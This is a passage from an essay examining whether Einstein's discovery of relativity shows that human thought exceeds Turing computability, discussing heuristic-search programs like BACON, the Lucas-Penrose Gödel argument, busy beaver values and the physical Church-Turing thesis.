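A defender of the impossibility premise can reply that writing down the formula is not the same as understanding it. Lorentz and Poincaré are strong evidence for this, because if the formula were the whole discovery, Poincaré would have made it too. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli made a related point about derivations like Ignatowsky's, saying that they give the general form of the formulas "but not their physical content" (quoted in *Yet another derivation of special relativity transformations without the second postulate*, 2014).

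With the complete formulas, an ether theory can predict the same measurements as Einstein's theory. But Einstein understood, as Poincaré did not, that *t*′ is what a moving observer's clock shows, whatever the clock is made of, and that no other time is truer. He drew conclusions about ordinary clocks, for example that one at the equator should run very slightly slower than one at a pole. (He had not yet considered gravity, whose effect on clocks cancels this one at sea level.) He also called the ether "superfluous".

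We could test a machine for most of this. We could ask it whether two flashes that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for another, or whether a moving candle burns more slowly, just as a moving clock ticks more slowly. We could check whether it uses *t*′ in problems that don't involve light. A program that passed such tests would have the ability that matters for AGI, whether or not it meant anything by its words.

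A program might even take Einstein's step of treating local time simply as time by following a rule. It could vary each quantity in a theory, check whether any prediction changes, and remove the quantity if none does. In the completed ether theory, a body's speed through the ether makes no difference to any measurement, so the program would remove it. Without that speed, nothing singles out one observer's time as the true one. The rule would sometimes mislead, because physicists have sometimes kept such idle quantities for good reasons. Poincaré knew that nobody could detect motion through the ether, and he kept the ether anyway. Applying the rule in the right place therefore takes some judgement, but a rule could still describe the step.

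The strongest reply is that Ignatowsky could choose his assumptions well because Einstein had shown him what to aim for. He kept the symmetries of space and the principle of relativity, and dropped universal time. In 1900 a physicist might have doubted Maxwell's equations, the rigidity of measuring rods, the experiments or a dozen other things. Universal time was so familiar that few people would have thought to doubt it, and a search can only drop an assumption that it has represented somehow. Einstein remarked that the physics of his time "tacitly assumes" that a moving rod has the same length as one at rest.

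This was surely the hard part, and it is where Einstein did better than his contemporaries. But he had reasons for his choice. Norton argues that Einstein could recognise the right idea among many strange ones because his long preparation had shown him that nothing else would work. A program can also eliminate alternatives by testing them, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. Tacit assumptions may be less of a problem for a program like Schlereth's than for a person, since its conversion rule has to state what happens to *t*.

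The step may also have been less improbable than the legend suggests. Norton, in *history of special relativity*, writes that once Maxwell's electrodynamics was in place, little could stop something like special relativity from emerging. Even the magnet and the wire offer a route to it. Norton shows elsewhere that if the electric field exists for some observers but not for others, observers must also disagree about simultaneity, though nobody knows whether Einstein noticed this before 1905. This doesn't prove that the physicists who were converging on the theory were carrying out an algorithm, but it does mean that the example gives little support to the idea that they could not have been.

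### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a stronger candidate for a conceptual leap than special relativity, because there was little experimental evidence that a new theory was needed. Its development is also much better documented.

Einstein's work toward general relativity began in 1907, when he was writing a review article about special relativity. Physicists knew that a body's resistance to acceleration is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it, which is why heavy and light objects fall equally fast. Newton's theory includes this fact but doesn't explain it. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so that someone in a small closed box couldn't tell whether the box was standing on the earth or accelerating through empty space. He later called this "the most fortunate thought of my life" (quoted in Straumann,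 2011, *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*).

By August 1912 Einstein had concluded that gravity is part of the geometry of space and time. He needed equations to relate this geometry to matter, but he didn't know the mathematics. He told Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who was now a mathematics professor in Zürich, "Grossmann, you must help me, otherwise I'll go crazy!" A notebook of their work survives.

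Straumann follows Einstein's calculations through the notebook. Einstein required the equations to agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak and matter moves slowly, conserve energy and momentum, respect the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and hold for accelerating observers. He wrote down one candidate after another and checked whether each one met these requirements. Beside one unwanted group of terms he wrote that they "should vanish", and he abandoned another calculation as "too complicated".

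Late in 1912 Einstein tried equations based on the Ricci tensor, a mathematical expression for curvature he had learned about from Grossmann. For weak gravity, they implied that matter has the same density everywhere, which would rule out stars. He changed the weak-gravity version to avoid this and arrived at exactly the equations his final theory gives for weak gravity. But these implied that space is slightly curved around a mass at rest, and he believed it had to be flat to agree with Newton. He was wrong, because the curvature of space has almost no effect on slow-moving bodies. In Straumann's view this mistake was probably one of the main reasons he gave up the approach, and the decision delayed him by almost three years.

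The historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn, in Physics Today (2015), emphasise a different mistake. To compare a candidate with Newton's law, Einstein had to restrict himself to certain coordinate systems, ways of labelling points in space and time. He made this restriction a permanent part of the theory, whereas a physicist today would use it for one calculation and then drop it. One candidate, which he had called the "probable gravitation tensor", then failed a test involving rotation that it would have passed without the restriction. He and Grossmann gave it up "with a heavy heart".

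In 1913 they published a different set of equations, which were wrong, and Einstein defended them for two years. He devised an argument that no equations valid in all coordinate systems could work, and another that his own were the only possible ones. In September 1915 he found that they gave the wrong result for rotation, and in October that his argument for their uniqueness was invalid. On 4 November he presented new equations based on the candidate he had abandoned. Over the next three weeks he corrected them twice and used the theory to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory had left unexplained. The final version is dated 25 November.

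Much of this looks like a search. Einstein generated candidates, tested them against a list, rejected a good one because a test was faulty, went down a wrong path and eventually returned. Even *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which argues that language models cannot make the leap to new axioms, describes the work of 1913 to 1915 as a search. Later in life, Einstein said he could have found the equations only by a purely formal mathematical principle, much as he suggested in his Oxford lecture. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading as a description of how he found the equations.

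The idea that started the search is less well documented. Einstein's list of requirements depended on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and we have no notebook recording how he came to think of that in 1907. A defender of the argument could be right that the leap happened then, before the search began. But in that case the best-documented years of Einstein's work provide no evidence for a step beyond algorithms, and the claim rests on a moment we know little about except from his recollections.

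### Discovery as heuristic search

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and a Nobel laureate in economics, thought no separate leap was necessary. His paper *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) argues that scientists make discoveries with the same mental processes people use to choose chess moves or diagnose diseases. In his account, they carry out a heuristic search, exploring possibilities with rules of thumb that often work but can fail. He thought "insight" was just recognition, as when an expert sees a familiar pattern.

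Simon's main evidence was a set of programs he wrote with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. They gave each program roughly the information a historical discoverer had, and the program found the same law. The Scientist's *Computerized Creativity*, a review of their 1987 book, lists laws associated with Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb, Snell, Black and Joule.

The programs that found laws in numbers were called BACON. Two of their rules were to compute the ratio of two quantities that increase together, and to compute the product when one increases as the other decreases. These two rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit, *P*. Here *D* is in multiples of the earth's distance and *P* is in years.

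| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* increase together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio decreases as *D* increases, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That increases as *D*/*P* decreases, so the program multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*². This value is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

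Critics object that BACON's designers had already done the hard part. Someone had to decide that the planets go round the sun, that their distances and periods matter but their colours don't, and that the law would consist of products and ratios. The program then needed only three steps to find it. Simon partly conceded the point, writing that one must have suitable data before looking for a formula. He compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins by telling the cook to catch the rabbit.

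One of Simon's own discoveries shows how much work can remain after a formula is found. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. Simon saw that these fractions fit 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), where *i* is the number of occurrences. BACON might have found this formula. Simon then had to explain why it holds, which he did by imagining an author who adds one word at a time, some new and some used before. He first met such data in the 1930s and found the explanation only in 1954. He counted both steps as problem solving, but admitted that he remembered finding the explanation even less clearly than finding the formula.

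Simon answered the critics that scientists also search for representations (ways of describing a problem), and that a program could do this too. His example was KEKADA, a program that simulated the biochemist Hans Krebs's research on how the body makes urea. When an experiment's result differed from what KEKADA had predicted, the program flagged it as surprising and searched for an explanation. But when Simon suggested that a similar program might have made one of his own early discoveries, he added that he was "waving my hands", since nobody had worked out which rules it would need. In 1987 the search for representations was mostly a proposal. The programs that invent new terms have since carried out part of it, within limits that their designers set.

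Simon's most relevant result for Einstein's case may be that BACON found laws more efficiently when its designers added rules that look for symmetries and conservation laws. The derivation of κ is an argument from symmetry, and it shows that only one number is needed to convert times. Someone would still have had to choose the conversion of times as a problem for BACON to investigate.

Einstein depended on other people too, but nobody who taught him knew about relativity, whereas BACON's designers knew which law they wanted it to find.

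## Is there evidence that human thought exceeds Turing computability?

Any finite text, including Einstein's papers, is the output of some Turing machine. So no finite list of achievements is beyond every Turing machine. Suppose that mathematicians had correctly answered a million questions of the form "does this program halt?" A machine could match that record by storing the questions with their answers and looking each one up, though it might fail on questions outside the record.

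The logician Martin Davis made the same point about hypercomputers. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), he imagines engineers unveiling the first one, with a guarantee that its output is an uncomputable sequence of whole numbers. However long the audience watches, it will see only finitely many numbers, and every finite list of numbers is the beginning of some computable sequences and some uncomputable ones.

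A well-tested theory of the brain could still provide evidence. If it implied that people can compute the halting function, we would have a good reason to believe that they can, even though we would only ever see finitely many answers. Similarly, we trust a pocket calculator because we know how it works, although it has only ever done finitely many sums, and those are compatible with its going wrong tomorrow. Timothy Chow (2004), who admired Davis's criticisms, pointed out that even counting the marbles in a jar requires assuming some physics.

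Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, said that nobody was denying that a universe with uncomputable processes is possible. He mentioned the idea that an infinite amount of time might pass near certain black holes and yet be observable by a finite being. But he thought that Turing's model covers every device built according to physics as we now understand it, so the burden of proof lies heavily on anyone who claims more. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Davis wrote that there is every reason to think that brains execute algorithms. He added that nobody knows whether they do anything else, although Ockham's razor favours the simpler view that they don't.

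### Does a lookup table explain anything?

A defender of the argument from Einstein can object that a lookup table doesn't explain how anyone found the answers, because someone had to know them before putting them in the table. This is correct, so the critic can't dismiss every discovery by saying "a table could do that". If a super-Turing mind explained the record of human discoveries better than any computable mind could, the record would be evidence for such a mind.

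But the computable explanations include every program that could have produced the answers from what people knew, and many of those are much better than a table. In the example of the million halting questions, suppose exactly 613,402 of the programs halt. A machine given this number can run all the programs in parallel until 613,402 have stopped. It can then report that the others never will. The number takes only 20 binary digits, while the table takes a million.

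Someone would still have to supply those 20 digits, and the machine might need longer than the age of the universe to finish. A person who correctly answered all million questions in an afternoon, including many that no known method could settle, would therefore be astonishing, and a super-Turing explanation would deserve serious attention. Nobody has done anything like this. Einstein's record is less suitable evidence because it isn't a list of answers to a problem known to be uncomputable.

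### The Gödel argument

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty about finite records with an argument that covers every possible machine. Lucas published it in 1961 in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human.

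The argument uses the idea of a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly those statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove. Let F be the corresponding formal system.
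2. If F is consistent, it can't prove the statement "F is consistent", which one can write as a statement about whole numbers.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
4. So she can prove something that F can't, and the machine doesn't match her after all.
5. This works for any machine, so no machine matches her.

Most critics object to the third step. By Gödel's theorem, *if* F is consistent, then there is a certain truth that F cannot prove. F can prove that conditional statement too, so knowing it gives the mathematician no advantage. She also needs to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know that the usual axioms for whole numbers are consistent, but F is supposed to capture everything she could ever prove, and a description of it might run to billions of lines that she has never seen.

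People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, published a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Hilary Putnam raised the objection about consistency in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. Lucas later conceded part of a related criticism by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, agreeing in *Satan stultified* that the argument can't be purely mathematical and needs some philosophical premises.

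*Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) discusses two replies that Turing gave to this kind of argument in 1950. The first is that people had only asserted, not proved, that the human intellect is free of such limits. The second is that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once, since there might be a cleverer machine that she can't catch out. Turing also said in 1948 that the theorems apply to machines that never make mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require infallibility.

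### Penrose's answers

Penrose replied to the point about mistakes that mathematicians can correct them by thinking again, so he was interested in what mathematicians would accept on reflection. He also drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. He concluded that mathematicians do not find out truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm" (quoted in Copeland 2008, *The Mathematical Objection*). An algorithm is sound if everything it proves is true.

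This conclusion is easier to defend, but it allows mathematicians to be machines. They might use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, or an algorithm that is very slightly unsound. Penrose found this implausible, partly because he doubted that natural selection would have given our ancestors an unfathomable algorithm for doing advanced mathematics. But trained neural networks are often unfathomable too, and they often solve problems outside their training data.

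In 1994 Penrose offered a new argument that doesn't require the mathematician to inspect F. The mathematician reasons, "Suppose that I am F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and F remains sound if I add the assumption that I am F. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement that this enlarged system can't prove. But I have worked out from the same assumption that the statement is true. So I am not F."

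The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the trouble comes from Ann's certainty that her own reasoning is sound, which leads to contradictions whether or not she is a machine. The sentence "Ann will never accept this sentence" shows how, without assuming that she is a machine. Suppose Ann is certain that she accepts only true sentences. If she accepted this one, it would be false, so she concludes that she will never accept it. But if she will never accept it, it is true. She therefore accepts it, which makes it false.

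Gödel knew about this kind of difficulty. According to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Gödel thought that a satisfactory solution to such paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine, but that nobody had found one yet.

Penrose's argument may also prove too much. Copeland points to a passage where Penrose admits that it works almost unchanged against the claim that people are oracle machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an imaginary extra part that supplies the values of some uncomputable function, such as the halting function. The argument also works against machines with more powerful oracles, and so on without end. So it would rule out a mind that computes the halting function, as well as a computable mind. Penrose called this "rather alarming". He suggested that the mind might differ from all these machines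 without being able to solve every case of the halting problem, but he did not say what such a mind would be.

Even if the Gödel argument worked, it would not show that conceptual leaps are uncomputable. Koellner says he is considering only which mathematical statements an idealised mind could produce, not abilities such as creativity.

### A theorem about trusted AI

A recent result sounds much like Lucas's conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. Under their strict definitions, an accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A human-level system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

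Let A be a system that judges whether programs halt on every input. The proof constructs a program G, which receives a program P and what is supposed to be a complete record of A's work on P. G checks whether the record is genuine and whether it ends with the verdict that P halts on every input. If either check fails, G stops. If both pass, G runs P on the same input that G received, then gives a different output from P's.

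If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly classified P as always halting. But A can never output the verdict that G always halts. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict. G would then run itself on the same input and produce an output different from its own, which is impossible. So anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G always halts, a verdict A can't output.

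This doesn't require humans to be super-Turing. The person's only advantage over A is the assumption that A is accurate, and a programmer could give a second computer the same assumption, which would let it print the same short proof. There would be another program that the second computer couldn't judge, but a person or a third computer could judge it by assuming the second is accurate. Retraining A to recognise G fixes only that case, because the same construction gives a new program that the retrained system can't judge.

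Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim to separate human reasoning from AI in general, and they distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose. Their definition of "human-level" differs from the ordinary one. A machine that sometimes made mistakes, as people do, would not be accurate in their sense, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could match people.

### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. He called this a "mathematically established fact".

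The human mind here is an idealised one with unlimited time and memory. Let K be the set of arithmetical statements that it could prove, and let T be the set of true ones. We assume that everything in K is true. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine produces exactly the statements in K.
2. All of these statements are true, so the machine's formal system is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, some statement in T is missing from the machine's output. Its negation is missing too, because it is false.
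4. The machine's output is K, so the idealised mind can neither prove nor refute that statement.

If the mind is a machine, some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable for us. Gödel noted that such problems might exist even if the mind is more than a machine.

Koellner restates all this in a formal system with explicit axioms for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove. The axioms strongly favour the opponents of mechanism, since they assume the mind can prove every truth of elementary logic, including truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's either-or follows from these axioms, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the claim that the mind is not a machine does not. Koellner thinks this should put an end to Lucas's argument and the first version of Penrose's.

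Gödel saw that his theorem does not rule out a machine that matches human mathematics exactly, provided that nobody can know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is true. He added that if we were such a machine, we could not completely understand our own functioning, and this inability would "wrongly appear" to us as the mind's inexhaustibility.

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine. He reached this conclusion by adding a premise from the mathematician David Hilbert, that people can in principle answer every precise mathematical question. Copeland calls this premise rationalistic optimism and considers it essential to Gödel's argument. It is a much stronger claim than anything in the argument from Einstein, which requires only that people have sometimes had new ideas. The evidence for it is a long but finite list of solved problems, and we would expect such a list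 even if some other problems were unsolvable.

### Is the mind always developing?

The argument by a major logician that comes closest to the argument from Einstein is in a short note Gödel published in 1972, on what he called a philosophical error in Turing's work. Turing's 1936 analysis of the clerk assumes that only a finite number of states of mind matter for a calculation. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (Chen, 2022) quotes Gödel's objection in full. Gödel wrote that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", because people understand abstract terms more and more precisely as they use them and keep acquiring new ones. The number of terms is finite at each stage, but Gödel thought that it might grow towards infinity, and that the mind might therefore go beyond any mechanical procedure.

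The standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, can't prove their own consistency. Adding the concept of a set of numbers, with suitable axioms, gives a stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent. That system can't prove its own consistency either, but adding sets of sets of numbers gives a third system that can prove the second consistent. Each new concept settles a question about whole numbers that the previous system left open, and this is the real phenomenon Gödel had in mind. It is a better example for the defender than Post's theorem, where the missing statement needs no new concept.

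However, a short program can write down the axioms for every system in this series, because every step adds sets of whatever the previous system was about. Gödel was thinking of stronger principles in set theory called axioms of infinity, which posit larger and larger infinite sets. He thought there might be a systematic but non-mechanical way to find them. But he admitted that nobody understood the process well enough to make it a definite procedure, and that a procedure yielding an uncomputable function would require a "substantial advance" in our understanding of mathematics.

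An unlimited number of mental states would also not show that thought exceeds Turing computability. A Turing machine has a fixed rule table, but it can keep writing on its tape, so the machine and tape together can be in infinitely many conditions. The mind would have to develop in a way that follows no computable rule. The logician Hao Wang pointed out that its development might follow such a rule, in which case a computer that modified itself could match the mind at every stage. Gödel told Wang much the same thing, saying that if the general plan for a whole race of machines is mechanical, one machine can sum up the race. Stephen Kleene was harsher and called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". Chen thinks this criticism is partly misdirected, because Gödel was not disputing Turing's definition of an algorithm.

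Gödel's criticism may also be unfair to Turing. In 1936, Turing was describing a clerk who follows fixed rules, which doesn't require the clerk's understanding to grow. Sieg argues that Turing was not trying to show that the mind can't go beyond mechanical procedures.

Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir also defend Turing, in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013). They point to his passage about δ, an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s. Turing said that, as far as anyone knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but not by a uniform process. After a while, he wrote, "an essentially new method is necessary". So he had already considered that people might keep inventing methods that no single machine contains.

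Copeland calls this the multi-machine picture of the mind. At each stage of its development, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine, and when it learns a new method it becomes equivalent to a different one. For Einstein, this would mean that one machine could match his thinking in 1904 and another his thinking in 1906. The picture fits what we know about people, but it leaves open whether the sequence of machines is computable. Copeland says the sequence is uncomputable if rationalistic optimism is true, so the argument again depends on Hilbert's premise.

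Defenders of the argument from Einstein may not want to accept another part of Gödel's position, his belief that the mind is separate from matter. He thought it very likely that the brain works basically like a digital computer, but because of this belief he did not conclude that the mind does too. He described the brain as "a computing machine connected with a spirit". He expected science to confirm this view, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to do everything that the mind observably does. Neuroscientists have not found such a shortage.

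### The busy beaver

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues tried to make Gödel's idea more precise with the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. It concerns Turing machines with *n* states that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. The problem is to find the largest number of 1s that any of the others leaves on the tape when it halts. Conscious Entities' *Computation unlimited* (2013) introduces the problem while asking why the limits of computation so rarely trouble us, given that the world is full of uncomputable problems.

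No program can solve the busy beaver problem for every *n*. If one could, programmers could use it to calculate a time limit for machines with *n* states, such that any machine still running after that limit will run for ever. They could then solve the halting problem by running each machine up to its limit. But mathematicians have found the first few values:

| States | Largest number of 1s | Proof published or announced |
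|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1962 |
| 2 | 4 | 1962 |
| 3 | 6 | 1965 |
| 4 | 13 | 1983 |
| 5 | 4,098 | 2024 |

When Bringsjord and colleagues wrote, the values were known only up to four states. Their central premise was that if people can find the value for *n* states, they can eventually find it for *n* + 1. If so, people can eventually find every value. No Turing machine can do that, so human minds would have to be super-Turing. They presented the argument as formidable but not conclusive.

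The discovery of the value for five states is consistent with the premise, but a computable mind could also have made it, and a trivial program can print all five numbers in the table. The premise is about every *n*, so five cases do very little to support it. If human thought is computable, the premise must fail for some *n*, but that *n* could be far larger than any number of states people will ever study.

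Computers also did most of the work. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning five-state machine in 1989 with a computer search. To prove that no other machine beats it, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge had to rule out about 181 million machines. Its members wrote programs that recognise various kinds of endless behaviour, and these settled nearly all the cases. Thirteen machines were so unusual that each needed its own proof, written by people. The proof checker Coq then verified the whole result. The thirteen proofs are the best example here of people finding new methods when the old ones fail. But nothing about them suggests that a program couldn't have found them, and each is a finite text that a program can check.

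The six-state value is much harder to find. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if, at any point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. As of 2025, nobody could prove whether it halts, although halting looks extremely unlikely because odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often. Finding the six-state value requires answering this question and others like it.

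To find busy beaver values for much larger machines, people would need new axioms. Mathematicians have constructed a machine with 748 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove that this machine runs for ever, so they can't settle the busy beaver value for 748 states. To find it, people would have to adopt stronger axioms and somehow know that they had chosen correctly. Gödel hoped that the developing mind could do this without limit, and the busy beaver argument relies on the same hope.

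### Chance

If the mind's development is uncomputable, something must make it so. Copeland suggests that Turing might have said randomness does, since Turing thought a learning machine should include a random element. A defender of the argument from Einstein might like this answer because a new idea often seems to come from nowhere.

Tossing a fair coin forever would almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence, because there are so many more infinite sequences than programs that the probability of getting one a program could print is zero. In this sense, a coin does something that no Turing machine can do. But it doesn't compute any particular function. For example, the tosses can't be used to find the values of the halting function, because they have nothing to do with whether programs halt.

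Random coin tosses don't let a computer exceed Turing computability either. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a machine with a fair coin gives the right value of a function more than half the time for every input, then an ordinary Turing machine can compute that function by trying every possible series of tosses.

Suppose a machine tosses three coins and then gives an answer. There are eight equally likely results. If six of them lead to the answer 7, an ordinary machine can work through all eight and calculate that 7 has a probability of 3/4. If the number of tosses has no fixed limit, the ordinary machine works through longer and longer series of tosses, keeping a running total of the probability of each answer, and stops when one total passes one half. This may take far longer than tossing the coins, but it always gives the right value.

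The theorem has an exception for a biased coin whose exact probability of heads is an uncomputable number. A machine can estimate that number more and more accurately by tossing the coin repeatedly, and the number's binary digits might even list the values of the halting function. But the machine would then be getting uncomputable answers that were already encoded in the coin's bias. Davis criticized proposed hypercomputers in general on this ground, arguing that they produce uncomputable outputs only because their designers assume uncomputable inputs. The method would also be slow, since even the twentieth binary digit would take something like a trillion tosses.

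Luck may well have helped Einstein, and random guesses can make a search much faster. But a program that tries every possible text in order of length would eventually reach any idea that someone could hit on by chance and write down. It would usually take far too long to be useful, but Turing computability sets no limit on time.

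## Does the objection itself assume that the brain is computable?

Defenders of the argument from Einstein can reply that the critics, too, are assuming what they want to prove. The critics say that the impossibility premise is false if the mind is computable, and defenders can ask for a reason to think that it is. A critic might answer that the brain is a physical object and that computers can reproduce whatever physical objects do. But nobody has proved that second claim, and because it covers brains, a critic could hardly be certain of it without already being certain that brains are computable.

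Philosophers with no stake in Schlereth's argument have made similar complaints. Pigliucci (2013) asked people to stop invoking Church–Turing "as a trump card" in favour of computational theories of mind. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the best-known arguments that use the Church–Turing thesis to support the view that computation explains our mental capacities, and judged them unsound. He treats that view as an empirical hypothesis.

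### A modest objection and a strong one

The counter-charge works against some critics but not others, because they are making two different objections.

The modest objection is just the charge of circularity, that nobody has given a good reason to believe the impossibility premise. It assumes that the mind is computable only for the sake of argument. Suppose a detective concludes that the murderer was an outsider because nobody in the house could open the gun cabinet. A colleague can point out that the detective never checked whether the butler had a key without claiming that the butler had one.

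The strong objection is that the impossibility premise is false:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it does all of a person's thinking.
2. A Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes.
3. So some Turing machine could reproduce what Einstein's brain did, including the leap.
4. So an algorithm can make a conceptual leap, and algorithmic AGI is possible in principle.

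This objection does make assumptions about brains. Gödel would have rejected its first step, because he thought the mind was separate from matter. Its second step is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis.

The strong objection is circular if the critic believes its second step because she is already sure that brains are computers. But she may instead believe it because of what physicists have learned about matter in general. She is then applying a general law to a particular case, which is not circular, although the brain might be an exception to the law. She still has to show that the law is well supported.

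### Is physics computable?

Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three versions of the physical thesis:

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable |
| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can also answer every question about how a physical system behaves |

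The super-bold version goes beyond the bold one because some questions concern the whole of the future. A computer might be able to calculate where the planets will be on any given date even if no program can determine whether they will stay together forever. The halting problem is also a question of this kind.

The strong objection depends on the bold version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, because the modest version is too weak unless the brain is a computing system, which is part of what people disagree about. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) defends only the modest version, and he doesn't think that everything in nature computes (orbiting planets, for example, do not).

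A critic doesn't need the super-bold version, so evidence against it doesn't help the defender much. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell, from a description of the forces between a material's particles, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the levels above. But this result concerns an infinite family of materials, and it doesn't show that any particular piece of matter does something a computer can't simulate.

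Faizal, Krauss and colleagues face the same difficulty in *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025). They argue from Gödel's theorem that any theory of everything written as a set of axioms will leave some truths unprovable, and that physics therefore needs "nonalgorithmic understanding". But a theory can leave truths unprovable even if a computer can simulate every system it describes. They also appeal to the Lucas–Penrose argument, so their paper can't provide independent support for it.

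The case for the bold thesis rests mainly on the enormous variety of systems that physicists have successfully simulated since David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of it in 1985. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a suggestion that physicists should adopt the thesis as an axiom. Physicists did something similar with the second law of thermodynamics, which began as the repeated experience that perpetual motion machines don't work. Copeland and Shagrir agree that the known laws of physics mostly give rise to computable functions. Fox's argument from quantum computers also supports the thesis. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) says the thesis is unproven but is the default hypothesis in physics and computer science.

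The thesis depends on the laws of nature. Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* quotes Deutsch on this point. Deutsch stressed that the reason people can build calculators, or do sums in their heads, "cannot be found in mathematics or logic". They can because the laws of physics happen to allow it, and with other laws, more might be possible. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* likewise warns against using the original Church–Turing thesis to rule out a proposed law of physics.

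There is at least one theoretical exception. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into an uncomputable result. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whom Copeland and Shagrir discuss, replied that the starting condition is too intricate to expect in nature, and that physicists never get beyond a few decimal places.

Genuine randomness would be another exception, but the critic doesn't need the bold thesis in this case. A simulation only has to produce something Einstein's brain might have done, not exactly what it did. If his brain had some chance of reaching relativity, a program that worked through the possible outcomes of the random events would find one in which his brain reached it.

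### Continuous quantities and noise

A Turing machine works with discrete symbols, while the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously. Piccinini made this kind of argument against one form of the bold thesis. There are far more real numbers than programs, so most quantities in a continuous world are uncomputable. A physical process that turns one such quantity into another does something no Turing machine can do, because the machine can't take the first number as input.

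Copeland and Shagrir answer that their version of the thesis requires only approximation. A machine that approximates the sum of two voltages never needs all their digits. To get the sum to within a thousandth of a volt, it needs each voltage to within half a thousandth, and to get the sum to within a millionth, it needs each to within half a millionth.

Noise makes it hard to believe that the brain's behaviour depends on all the digits. If the random jostling of molecules keeps changing a voltage by about one part in a thousand, the first two or three digits can still carry information from one moment to the next. But the tenth digit changes constantly, so a brain couldn't store a value of the halting function there and read it back later. Abramson's imaginary machine with infinitely precise numbers gets its extra power from the digits that noise destroys. Consistent with this, *Computability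 and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) cites a 1986 statement of the thesis, according to which a digital computer can simulate any analogue computer with finite resources.

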